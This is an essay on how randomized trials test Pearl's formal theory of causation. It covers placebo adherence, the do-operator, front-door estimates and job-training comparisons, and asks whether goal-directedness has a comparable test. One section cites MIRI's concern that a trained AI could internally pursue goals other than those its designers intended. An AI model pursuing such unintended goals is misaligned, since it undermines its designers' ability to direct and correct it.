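# Randomized experiments as a test for theories of causation, and whether goal-directedness has an equivalent

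## Formal theories of cause and the question of how to test them

A formal theory of causation is a mathematical method for working out what would happen if someone changed something in the world. The best known is by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Investigators can compare its predictions with the results of randomized trials, experiments in which chance decides who receives a treatment. Doctors and statisticians trusted such trials well before Pearl wrote down his theory, so a mismatch would count against the theory. Some researchers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, would like an equally precise theory of goal-directedness (roughly, behaving as one does because of the outcome the behavior brings about) and of optimization (a process that brings about a narrow set of outcomes from a wide range of starting points). It is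 much less clear what experiment could show such a theory to be wrong.

Scientists struggled with the idea of cause long before anyone had a theory of it to test. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the text of a 1996 lecture, credits the philosopher David Hume with the argument that most shook the idea. Hume held that people call one thing the cause of another when they have always observed the two together. By that standard, the rooster's crow causes the sunrise. Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that advanced science has no use for causes because its equations can be solved for any of their quantities. Given force = mass × acceleration, one can calculate any of the three quantities from the other two, yet people say that the force causes the acceleration, never the reverse. Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, wanted to replace cause and effect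 with tables of how often things occur together.

### Men who took their dummy pills

A heart trial from the 1960s shows a problem with Pearson's proposal. The Coronary Drug Project enrolled 8,341 men between 1966 and 1969, all of whom had already had a heart attack, and randomly assigned each to one of five drug treatments or a placebo. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, discuss the 2,787 men on placebo. Five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points higher among the men who took at least 80% of their pills than among those who took fewer. About a fifth of the placebo group died within five years, so a drug that produced such a gap would be remarkable, but these pills contained no drug.

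Taking the pills was associated with surviving, probably because of a confounder, something that influences both the treatment and the outcome and so distorts their association. A man whose heart is failing may skip pills because he feels ill, and he is also more likely to die. Murray and Hernán adjusted for differences in smoking, exercise, blood pressure, other illnesses and much else, including changes during the trial. In an earlier analysis, this cut the gap from 10.9 points to 2.5. Their main 2018 analysis cut it to 0.01, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −12.2 to 13.2 points, wide enough to include the original gap. They also assume that taking a dummy pill has no psychological effect on the risk of death, which seems fair for death but less so for pain.

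Researchers can adjust only for confounders they have measured. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large study that included a trial of hormone therapy, women who took their placebo faithfully had fewer heart attacks, strokes, breast cancers and deaths than women who did not. According to *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*, the more than 800 risk factors the study recorded did not account for the difference, which was probably due to confounders it had not measured well enough.

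### Seeing and doing

In Pearl's theory, investigators represent such a situation with a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow between variables stands for a direct causal influence. *Causal inference*, a guide for epidemiologists, explains that every arrow has a single head and that no chain of arrows may lead back to where it started, on the assumption that a variable cannot cause itself. For the placebo group, a simple graph has one arrow from health to pill-taking and another from health to death. It has no arrow from pill-taking to death, which amounts to a claim that taking the placebo does not directly affect the risk of death.

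A made-up example illustrates what follows from this graph. Suppose half the men are robust and half are frail, and that 10% of the robust men and 30% of the frail men die within five years, whether or not they take their pills. If 80% of the robust men and 40% of the frail men take their pills, two thirds of the pill-takers are robust, and the death rate among pill-takers is 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 30%, or about 17%. Only a quarter of the men who skip their pills are robust, and the death rate in that group is 1/4 × 10% + 3/4 × 30% = 25%. The pills therefore appear to lower the death rate by about eight percentage points, even though they have no effect.

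Now suppose that someone makes every man take the pills. Half of them are still robust, so 1/2 × 10% + 1/2 × 30% = 20% die. If someone keeps the pills from every man, 20% die again. In Pearl's notation the observer's figures are

P(death | pills) ≈ 17% and P(death | no pills) = 25%,

while the figures under intervention are

P(death | do(pills)) = P(death | do(no pills)) = 20%.

The vertical bar means "given that we see". The do-operator, do(x), means that someone sets the variable to x from outside, whatever its value would otherwise have been. This deletes every arrow that points into the variable on the graph and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, which Pearl calls surgery. Without the arrow from health to pill-taking, the pill-takers are no longer an unusually healthy group.

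Observations alone do not reveal which surgery to perform. Pearl shows this with two equations, Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. In one machine X drives Y and Y drives Z, so forcing Y to 0 makes Z equal 1 and does not change X. A second machine satisfies the same equations, but in it Z drives Y and Y drives X, so forcing Y to 0 makes X equal 0 and does not constrain Z. Someone who only watched the machines run would record the same relation between the numbers in both. Predicting the effect of an intervention therefore requires either an experiment or causal assumptions in addition to the data, as *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, an ecological study that uses Pearl's method, explains.

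### What a randomized trial does

The statistician Ronald Fisher devised the randomized experiment decades before the do-operator, and Pearl describes it as combining two steps. The investigators intervene by giving the treatment to some patients who would never have sought it and a placebo to some who would have. They also use a coin flip, or its equivalent, to choose which patients get which. Nothing about a patient's health, income or character affects the coin flip, so in a large trial the two groups have nearly the same mix of robust and frail people. Apart from chance differences, the groups also match in traits that nobody thought to measure, which adjustment cannot guarantee.

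In the Coronary Drug Project the groups that chance had formed hardly differed. After five years 20.9% of the men on placebo had died, against 20.0% on the drug clofibrate and 21.2% on niacin. (The investigators stopped the other three drug treatments early because of adverse events.)

Randomization protects against confounding only when the analyst compares the groups as they were originally assigned. Dodd, White and Williamson (2017), in *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, note that about a third of the men in each group, clofibrate and placebo, took less than 80% of their pills. Comparing men by how many pills they took brings the confounder back, and the 10.9-point gap comes from a comparison of this kind, made inside a randomized trial. Comparing the original groups estimates the effect of prescribing clofibrate to men like these,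 a third of whom will not take it properly, but not its effect on a man who takes every pill.

### The argument from trials to theories

Put together, these facts support an argument about how a formal theory of cause can earn belief.

1. People accepted the randomized trial as a way to settle whether a treatment works before the formal theory existed, and for reasons that did not depend on it.
2. Given a causal graph and suitable data on people whom nobody randomized, the formal theory yields a prediction of what a randomized trial would find.
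3. The trial may find something else.
4. So something outside the theory could show it to be wrong, and when its predictions do come true, that is evidence in its favor and no mere consequence of its definitions.

Pearl's lecture contains most of the material for this argument, but he uses it for a different purpose. He takes the trial as a "universally accepted procedure" and shows that the idea of surgery explains why it works. He comes close to the argument when he discusses smoking. In the decades when the tobacco industry disputed that cigarettes cause lung cancer, Fisher and other statisticians pointed out that an unknown gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and the cancer. If the gene were the full explanation, P(cancer | do(smoke)) would equal P(cancer), and making people smoke or stop smoking would not change their risk of cancer. Pearl remarks that controlled experiments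 could have decided between the two models, had they been possible and legal.

The first premise slightly oversimplifies the history. The statistician Jerzy Neyman wrote down a formal notation for the effects of treatments in 1923, in the setting of controlled experiments, so the mathematics and the trials partly developed together. But Fisher did not use that notation, and the doctors who ran the Coronary Drug Project did not need a do-operator to interpret their results.

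A more serious worry is that it is unclear what a failed prediction would refute. Defenders of the theory can always reply that the mathematics was fine and the graph was wrong because it left out some confounder. A causal Bayesian network, the kind of causal graph that carries probabilities, is in itself only a mathematical object. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes it as one distribution for undisturbed observation plus a procedure for deriving the distributions under interventions, and asks what makes such an object a model of the world. A single trial therefore tests a graph and the theory together. The theory is still open to refutation, because it assumes that people can change one mechanism and leave the others as they were. Engineers rely on this assumption when they swap one part of a circuit. If interventions in medicine or economics regularly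 disturbed everything else, predictions from even the best-supported graphs would keep failing, and investigators would have reason to drop the theory along with the graphs.

An external test, then, is a procedure that people accept as settling a question before, and independently of, the formal definition on trial. The randomized trial owes its standing as one to three features:

- Prior acceptance. People trusted it before the formal theory existed. A theorist who gets to choose the test afterwards can choose one that the theory passes.
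- Independence. Investigators can run it without the theory. They need a way to toss a coin, a treatment, and an outcome they can count, and death is an easy outcome to count.
- Risk. Its result can go against the theory. If every possible result would fit, passing the test means nothing.

A procedure may put a theory at real risk of failing and still not convince anyone who doubts the definition the procedure relies on.

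### Why alignment researchers want a theory of goals

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a formal measure of goal-directedness because they consider it a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) at Google DeepMind offer a formal definition of agency to help researchers model AI systems and the incentives they face.

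The most ambitious version of this hope comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) compares training AI systems to evolution. Natural selection favored whatever spread an organism's genes, but the humans it produced pursue aims that merely correlated with spreading genes, and they invented birth control. Engineers who train an AI system to be good at one thing might likewise end up with a system that pursues another. To guard against this, they would need to say exactly what it means for a system to optimize for something internally, and Soares does not think anyone can yet. He writes that if pressed to explain "optimization" and "aiming", he would have to take care not to talk nonsense himself.

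He calls the remedy deconfusion, meaning that one becomes able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In one of his examples, even the best mathematicians in 1700 were confused about what happens when one adds 8 to infinity, whereas a student today can avoid that confusion by using the concepts of Georg Cantor and his successors. In another, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations and intuitions about electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later put them into a few equations that other people could use.

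A proposed concept of optimization might remove confusion or only replace it with symbols, and it is unclear how anyone would tell which. Soares concedes that, for now, one must judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding makes possible. Among his own examples, Maxwell's theory had to fit Faraday's experiments, but mathematicians came to accept Cantor's concepts without any experiments. Cantor's case is one reason to doubt that a theory of agents must have an experimental test.

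Agents are causal systems, but they fit the formal theory of cause badly, so its test may not carry over easily to goal-directedness. In Daniel Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, praises Pearl's framework for recovering structure from statistical data but describes its difficulty with agents. A Go player predicts what will follow from a move, and that prediction influences the move, which influences what follows. Adding an arrow from the outcome to the prediction that mirrors it would create a loop, which causal graphs do not allow.

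An experimenter can flip a coin to decide where to put cheese in a maze, and establish beyond reasonable doubt that its position affects a mouse's path. Two people who accept this result may still disagree about whether the mouse has the goal of eating cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises this problem by asking whether wanting cheese tomorrow counts as wanting cheese, and whether an animal wants cheese if it wants cheese with olives but never cheese alone. The paper concludes that "goal-directedness cannot claim to be an objective measure", and that a score for it only shows how well some formal model fits the system.

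Others are more hopeful. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene in a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and maintains one. The results of such tests may well be able to contradict the paper's definition. But a reader who does not already share its idea of a goal has no prior reason to treat the results as decisive, whereas people who disagreed about the nature of causation could all agree to run a trial of clofibrate. It is an open question whether goals have an equivalent test, one that people already trusted to show what an animal or a machine is after, that an experimenter could run without first choosing a formal definition, and whose results could contradict the definition being tested.

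## Why a randomized trial measures what the do-operator describes

Statisticians developed the randomized trial and the mathematics of causal effects over the same seventy years, often with little contact between the two efforts. Neyman's 1923 notation comes from a Polish paper about comparing crop varieties on a field where the soil differs from plot to plot. The English translation, *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990), uses his surname at the time. The paper assigns each plot a potential yield for each variety, meaning the yield that variety would give if sown there. A plot can grow only one variety, so all but one of its potential yields stay unknown.

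Neyman pictured one urn for each variety. The urn holds a ball for every plot, marked with the plot's number and the variety's potential yield there. Drawing a ball stands for sowing the variety on that plot, and the balls with the same plot number then vanish from the other urns. If every ball has the same chance of coming out, the comparison between two varieties is right on average:

E(x₁ − x₂) = a₁ − a₂

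Here x₁ and x₂ are the average yields on the plots that received each variety, a₁ and a₂ are the average yields each variety would give over the whole field, and E is the average over all possible draws. Neyman could not estimate the correlation between two varieties' yields on the same plot, since each plot grows only one. He advised experimenters to assume a perfect correlation, which may overstate the error.

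Neyman's urns are a model of a field trial, but Fisher persuaded experimenters to actually assign varieties to plots at random. He worked at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, and recommended random arrangement of plots in his 1925 textbook for research workers. He explained his reasons in *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926). He wanted greater precision and a valid estimate of error, that is, of how large a difference between varieties chance alone would produce. According to *Technique of Field Experiments*, a Rothamsted conference paper, many ways of laying out a field allow no strictly valid estimate.

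The best-known illustration opens the second chapter of *The Design of Experiments* (Fisher, 1937; first published in 1935). A lady claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone who cannot taste the difference has one chance in 70 of sorting them all correctly. Fisher's calculation requires the random order, but it doesn't require a theory of taste or causation.

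Medicine followed in the 1940s, when the British Medical Research Council tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. Yoshioka (1998), in *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin*, recounts that the investigators used random sampling numbers and sealed envelopes, where earlier trials had often treated every other patient. When treatment alternates, a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the drug can choose whom to enroll. The James Lind Library's *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* calls the 1948 report a landmark partly because it described the steps that kept doctors from knowing assignments in advance. Chalmers (2011), in *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation*, notes that some medical historians trace the randomized clinical trial to statistical thinking. But the reason to keep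 doctors from choosing who gets the drug can be understood without statistics.

The formal theory now associated with Pearl came later and drew on the work of several people. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew path diagrams in 1921. In 1960 the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold represented an intervention by deleting an equation from a model. In 1974 the statistician Donald Rubin extended potential outcomes to studies without randomization, and in 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins derived a general formula for the effects of treatments that change over time. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, combined diagrams with the deletion of equations and gave graphical tests for whether an effect can be calculated from non-experimental data. He wrote set(x) where he would later write do(x).

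Wright's diagrams and Neyman's notation came before Fisher's advice. But a trial can test a rule that predicts its result from assumptions and non-randomized data, and general rules of this kind came decades after the streptomycin trial.

### One example, seen and then done

Suppose a pill works only by raising the level of some substance in the blood. Let X = 1 if a person takes the pill, M = 1 if the blood level is high, and Y = 1 if the person recovers. A hidden trait U marks people as robust (U = 1) or frail (U = 0), and nobody records it. Half of all people are robust. Robust people take the pill with probability 0.8 and frail people with probability 0.2. The blood level is high with probability 0.8 in those who take the pill and 0.2 in those who do not. The chance of recovery is

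P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.3M + 0.5U.

The graph has arrows U → X, X → M, M → Y and U → Y. Someone who merely watches finds that 80% of pill-takers are robust, against 20% of the others, so

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.74

P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.26.

The observed difference is 0.48. If someone instead decides for everybody, half of each group is robust whatever the decision, and

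P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.59

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41.

The true effect is 0.18. The remaining 0.30 of the observed difference comes from robust people choosing the pill.

### Why the coin removes the arrow

Pearl writes one equation for each variable, in which the variable depends on its direct causes and on an independent random disturbance. For the pill, X depends on U, M depends on X, and Y depends on M and U. The probability of any combination of values is then a product with one factor for each variable:

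P(u, x, m, y) = P(u) · P(x | u) · P(m | x) · P(y | m, u).

Surgery on the graph corresponds to deleting the equation for X and putting a fixed value in its place. The factor P(x | u), which describes how people choose, drops out and the others stay:

P(u, m, y | do(x)) = P(u) · P(m | x) · P(y | m, u).

Summing this over all values of u and m gives P(y | do(x)). The same sum produced 0.59 and 0.41.

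A trial also replaces the equation for X, but with a coin instead of a fixed value. Call the coin C. Nothing in the graph influences C, and X now depends on C alone, so the arrow from U to X is gone. Any other arrow into X would go the same way, including arrows from causes that nobody has thought of. Inside the trial the product becomes

P(u) · P(C = x) · P(m | x) · P(y | m, u).

An investigator looks at the people who got treatment x and counts how many recovered. In the mathematics this means summing over u and m and dividing by the probability of being in that group, which is P(C = x). The same number stands in the numerator, so it cancels, and what remains is

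P(y | x) in the trial = Σ P(u) · P(m | x) · P(y | m, u) = P(y | do(x)),

where Σ adds over u and m. The coin need not be fair, because its probability cancels whatever it is. All that matters is that U has the same distribution among people who got the pill and people who did not.

Pearl makes the same point with paths. A back-door path from X to Y is a route along the arrows, in either direction, that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Here, that path is X ← U → Y. When a graph has no back-door path, observing a value of X and setting X to that value give the same probabilities for Y. Assigning X by coin flip removes every arrow into X, so no back-door path remains.

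### Predicting the trial without running it

The formal theory also lets us predict this trial's result from records of X, M and Y, without measuring U. Pearl calls the method the front-door criterion, and the graph must meet three conditions. X must affect Y only through M. Nothing may confound X and M. And X must block every back-door path from M to Y, so that comparing people with the same X removes the confounding between M and Y. The pill's graph meets all three. The third holds because the only back-door path from M to Y is M ← X ← U → Y, which X blocks.

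The method estimates the effect in two links. The effect of X on M is just the observed association, since nothing confounds it. For the effect of M on Y, one compares people with the same X and then averages over how common each value of X is. The formula chains the two:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) · Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) · P(x′).

The x′ runs over both values of X, whichever treatment the question is about. The records of the pill would show these recovery rates:

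| | High blood level (M = 1) | Low blood level (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill (X = 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Did not (X = 0) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Half the people take the pill, so the averages over X are 0.65 for a high blood level and 0.35 for a low one. Then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.41.

The difference is 0.18, the true effect, and U appears nowhere in the calculation.

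A trial with 1,000 people in each group should produce about 590 recoveries with the pill and 410 without. The standard error of the difference, its typical chance variation, is √(0.59 × 0.41/1,000 + 0.41 × 0.59/1,000), or about 0.022, so roughly 19 trials out of 20 would find a difference between 0.14 and 0.22. The naive prediction of 0.48 is more than 13 standard errors from the true difference, so the trial would reject it. It would not reject the front-door prediction of 0.18, though a trial of this size could not distinguish 0.18 from 0.20.

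The front-door prediction can fail too. In a second world, the pill also helps directly, bypassing the blood, so that P(Y = 1) = 0.05 + 0.3M + 0.1X + 0.5U, with everything else as before. The true effect there is 0.28. In a third world, the pill has no direct effect and the original recovery equation holds, but robust people take the pill with probability 0.9 and frail people with probability 0.1. The true effect there is 0.18. Data on X, M and Y would be identical in these two worlds, including every cell of the table (0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15). The front-door formula therefore gives 0.18 for both, and more observations of these variables would not reveal that it is wrong in the second. A trial with 1,000 people per group would, since 0.28 is more than four standard errors from 0.18.

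Critics doubted that many real problems meet the front-door conditions. In Pearl's illustration, X is smoking, M is tar in the lungs, Y is cancer and U is a gene. Guido Imbens and Rubin, in a comment published with Pearl's paper, objected that smokers may live more often in cities and so breathe in tar from polluted air, which would confound smoking with tar. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth, commenting in the same issue, thought that researchers could probably assume the conditions with any confidence only in exceptional cases. Pearl replied that the graph shows the assumption of no such confounding as a missing link between smoking and tar, which any reader can challenge. That is fair, but the assumption can still be false, and we need evidence rather than algebra to learn how such estimates compare with the results of real trials.

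### What the trial takes for granted

The derivation depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail: the coin flip fully determines X, it affects Y only through X, and one person's treatment does not affect other people's outcomes.

Some people may not comply with the coin's assignment. Suppose all robust people in the pill group take the pill, 40% of the frail ones refuse, and nobody in the other group can get it. Comparing the groups as assigned gives 0.144, the effect of offering the pill. Comparing everyone who took it with everyone who did not gives about 0.28, because the refusers are all frail. Pearl draws this as a graph in which no arrow enters the assignment, but hidden factors influence both whether people take the pill and how they respond to it. Without further assumptions, data from such a trial usually give only an upper and a lower bound on the pill's effect. Imbens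 and Rubin point to one such assumption, that nobody would do the opposite of whatever they were assigned. Investigators can then recover the average effect among people who would follow either assignment. In the example, this is 0.144 divided by 0.8, the share who comply, which again gives 0.18.

Assignment may also affect the outcome in ways other than through the drug. Patients who learn that they are in the treatment group may sleep better or see their doctor more often, and the trial then measures the combined effect of the drug and of knowing they received it. Randomization alone does not prevent this, but a placebo that neither patients nor their doctors can tell from the drug does.

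Statisticians use the term "no interference" for the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Vaccines easily violate it, because a vaccinated person infects fewer neighbors, and the neighbors' outcomes therefore depend on someone else's coin flip. On a farm, fertilizer can wash from one plot into the next. Neyman's scheme also assumes no interference, since each ball carries a single yield for its plot and variety, whatever the farmer sows next door.

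### Is the trial outside the theory?

Every assumption above is a claim about causes, including the claim that nothing influences the coin except how it was thrown. One could therefore argue that the trial is part of the theory of causation it is supposed to test. On this view, a trial is an unusually well-built causal model with few arrows, and its agreement with the front-door formula is agreement between two applications of the same theory.

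Pearl's definitions lend this some support. The statistician David Freedman worried that real interventions might disturb more than their target. Pearl answered that his hypothetical intervention leaves every other mechanism intact "by definition", and that anyone who uses the theory to predict the effect of a physical intervention has to assume the same of it. A defender of the theory could then dismiss any trial that seemed to contradict it by saying that the trial's intervention had disturbed other mechanisms.

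Pearl also denies that causal claims need trials to be meaningful. In a blog post titled *Causal inference*, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends thinking about an observational study by comparing it to a hypothetical controlled experiment. Pearl replied in the comments that modern causal inference made most of its progress only after researchers learned to speak of causes without referring to trials. If he is right about meaning, the theory does not define its terms by trials. That supports treating trials as an external check, since a theory that defined "effect" as "whatever a trial finds" could hardly be wrong about trials.

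The case for independence is that a trial needs few assumptions. Neyman's and Rubin's potential outcomes justify it without a graph. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the pill and one without. The coin flip is unrelated to either, so the outcomes of the people who got the pill are a random sample of everyone's outcomes with the pill, and their average estimates the average for all. This argument doesn't involve U or M. In his comment on Pearl's paper, Robins showed that Pearl's model with independent disturbances amounts to treating every variable in the graph as something an experimenter could manipulate, and as if chance had assigned it given what came before. A trial requires this only of the treatment.

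The front-door prediction for the pill depends on claims about blood levels and hidden traits that the trial does not use. If those claims are false, as in the world where the pill also helps directly, the trial result will differ from the prediction. The trial is a weak check only on the assumptions that both methods share. In the vaccine example, a small trial among mostly unvaccinated people and a front-door estimate from the same population could agree perfectly about how vaccinating one person affects that person, yet neither would show what happens when everyone gets vaccinated.

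The 1995 discussants of Pearl's work behaved as if randomized trials were a standard independent of his theory. Paul Rosenbaum called Pearl's definition of a causal effect "an enormous web of assumptions" that nobody had given reason to believe. One of his examples was vitamin C. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling reported that it prolonged the lives of cancer patients, compared with untreated patients they took to be similar. Charles Moertel and colleagues randomized patients in 1985 and found no evidence of a benefit. Rosenbaum also cited the Coronary Drug Project, where 15% of the men who took their clofibrate died within five years, against 25% of those who did not. He drew a causal chain from treatment assignment, to the amount of clofibrate consumed, to survival, and argued that applying Pearl's front-door theorem would lead to the wrong conclusion that the drug improved survival.

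Pearl accepted both trial results but disputed the causal graphs. He replied that hidden factors may have influenced both treatment and survival in the 1976 vitamin C study, and that the theory yields no estimate from such a graph. The theory therefore made no prediction about vitamin C that the trial could refute. He also replied that Rosenbaum's chain for clofibrate left out whatever makes some men both careful about taking their pills and likely to live, and that it implied patterns the trial's data contradict. Both replies seem right. They also show that a disagreement between an observational study and a trial tests the theory only if someone has committed to a graph from which the theory derives an estimate.

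Pearl also replied to Rosenbaum that his own predictions perfectly match those of other formal approaches, such as Robins's. They do, but agreement between two pieces of mathematics cannot show that patients or oat fields behave as predicted, whereas a trial can.

Suppose nobody had ever derived why randomization works, and doctors just trusted it. Investigators could still compare trial results with the formula's. Agreement across many cases would be hard to explain if both were wrong, because they can fail for different reasons, the formula when the graph omits an arrow and the trial when patients drop out. Investigators could also check the trial itself by giving two random groups the same pill and confirming that the results differ no more than chance allows. But they could not explain which departures from the protocol matter, and they would have less to say to a skeptic who asks why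 the trial should prevail when the two disagree. Trust alone is a poor answer, since doctors trusted bloodletting for centuries. A better answer, which doesn't require the do-operator, is that random assignment keeps a patient's chances of survival from influencing who gets the drug. That is a causal argument, but people who had never seen a causal graph understood it in 1948.

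## Studies that estimated the same effect with and without randomization

If a causal graph is right, the effects calculated with formulas derived from it must match the results of a large, well-run trial. Outside made-up examples, nobody knows that the graph is right, so investigators learn how often such predictions come true by making them where someone has also run a trial. In a within-study comparison, they estimate an effect from a randomized trial, estimate it again from people who were not randomized, and compare the two estimates.

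### Job training with borrowed controls

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison in 1986. He used the National Supported Work demonstration, a program that gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training and then helped them look for work. The men were former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts, and the women were on welfare. The organizers had randomly assigned about 6,600 people in ten cities to the program or a control group. In the part of the trial that LaLonde analyzed, the program raised yearly earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. In slides from January 2026, Imbens and Xu put the effect at roughly $4,500 in current dollars. Their *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reviews LaLonde's paper and the four decades of work that followed it.

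LaLonde then set the randomized control group aside and looked for a substitute in two national surveys, as an evaluator without a trial would have to do. The men in the surveys were poor substitutes. The men in the trial were about 25 years old on average, about one in six was married, and they had earned around $3,000 in 1975. The men in the two surveys averaged 33 and 35, most were married, and they had earned $14,000 and $19,000. LaLonde tried to make the groups more alike by dropping the survey members who differed most from the trainees, and he ran seven regression models that adjusted for factors such as age, education, race and earlier earnings.

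On the trial data, all seven models gave about the same estimate. With the survey controls, the estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, implying that the training had done serious harm. Their standard errors were modest, so an evaluator who saw only one of these estimates might have thought it precise. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did not help identify the good ones. LaLonde concluded that evaluations of this kind "may contain large and unknown biases resulting from specification errors".

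In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same trial. They estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his characteristics would be in the program, and compared trainees only with survey men who had similar scores. Their estimates came close to the trial's. But they included only men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which left 185 of LaLonde's 297 male trainees. The trial's estimate for this subsample was $1,794, more than twice the original figure.

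Imbens and Xu reran the comparison on Dehejia and Wahba's subsample with nine adjustment methods, some based on machine learning. Without adjustment, the trainees earned $8,497 less than the men in the first survey, but all nine methods gave positive estimates. After Imbens and Xu dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates clustered around the trial's figure for the remaining men, $1,911. Results were worse with the second survey. The nine estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 on the full sample. On the trimmed sample they were all negative, while the trial's figure was $306, though the standard errors were too large to establish a real difference. Most of the modern estimates were also negative on LaLonde's original male sample, where the trial estimate was $886.

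Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which estimated the training's effect on 1975 earnings. The training took place after 1975, so the true effect was zero. The estimate was close to zero with the randomized controls, but every method gave a large negative estimate when the controls came from either survey. This is strong evidence that the trainees differed from similar-looking survey men in ways the data did not capture. However, the test has to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, so the result could also mean that those earnings are themselves the main confounder. Imbens and Xu think the famous success on the first survey may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence".

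The full first-survey data gave about the right average effect of training, but many of the predictions for individual men were badly wrong. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect for each trainee's combination of characteristics. The estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the trial data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the survey data.

### Students who chose their own training

LaLonde's comparison changed more than how people were assigned to the program. The men in the survey lived in different places, and different interviewers questioned them for a different purpose. Any of these differences could make the two estimates disagree. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to either a randomized or a nonrandomized experiment.

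Researchers recruited psychology students at an American university, tested their vocabulary, mathematics, personality and much else, and then randomly split 445 of them into two groups. One group of 235 was randomly assigned a 15-minute lesson in either vocabulary or mathematics. The other 210 students chose a lesson, and 62% of them chose vocabulary. Everyone sat in the same sessions and took the same test afterwards, so the groups differed only in whether students chose their lesson.

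The table gives the estimated gain from each lesson, in points on the matching part of the test. The mathematics part had 18 points and the vocabulary part 30.

| | Mathematics | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decided | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Students chose, no adjustment | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Students chose, regression on the measured traits | 3.85 | 8.21 |
| Students chose, adjusted only for sex, age, marital status and ethnicity | 4.84 | 8.77 |

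Students tended to choose the subject they liked, which made both lessons look more effective than they were. Regression on all the measurements removed 84% of this overestimate for mathematics and 94% for vocabulary, but regression on the four traits that researchers usually have removed only 17% and 30%. An investigator with only those four would have had no warning of the remaining bias, because the usual checks showed that the two groups were well balanced on those traits. The groups differed in other traits, such as liking mathematics.

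These percentages deserve less trust than they usually get. The mathematics gap of 1.00 point is only about one and a half times its standard error, and the vocabulary gap of 0.75 is a little over one standard error. Shadish and colleagues call the evidence that the two halves differed borderline, so part of the gap that the regression removed may have been chance. The study shows more convincingly that adjusting for poorly chosen measurements leaves most of the gap in place. It shows this for a lesson lasting a quarter of an hour, where investigators could ask every student in advance about the reasons for their choice of lesson.

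### Drug trials rebuilt from medical records

Medicine offers many more pairs to compare, because researchers can imitate published drug trials using insurance records. In a target trial emulation, they write down a trial's protocol (who may enter, what the treatments are, when follow-up begins) and select patients from the records who fit it. The largest project, RCT-DUPLICATE, emulated 32 trials that mattered to drug regulators. According to Heyard and colleagues in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, the project chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and entry criteria could be measured in insurance claims, and used three American databases, pooling their results where possible. The correlation between the emulated and randomized effects was 0.82.

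Since the project had selected trials that suited its data, this may be close to the best case. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) searched for every emulation of a specific trial published since 2010 and found 106 pairs in 49 studies. The correlation between the emulations' estimates and the trials' was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.69. In 79% of the pairs the two estimates differed by no more than chance would explain, which is a lenient standard when either estimate is imprecise. The emulations were hardly biased on average, since the ratio of their effects to the trials' was 0.97, where 1 would mean no average difference. But errors in opposite directions partly offset each other in that average, as emulations tended to give lower estimates than the trials for blood clots and higher ones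 for respiratory outcomes.

*Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* reports the same pattern for older drug studies, most of which did not try to copy a particular trial. Across 29 reviews, the median ratio was 0.92, but 43.2% of the comparisons showed differences the reviewers called extreme. In 17.6%, the observational and randomized estimates differed significantly and had opposite directions. The fact that errors cancel out across many drugs does not help a doctor who has to decide about one drug at a time.

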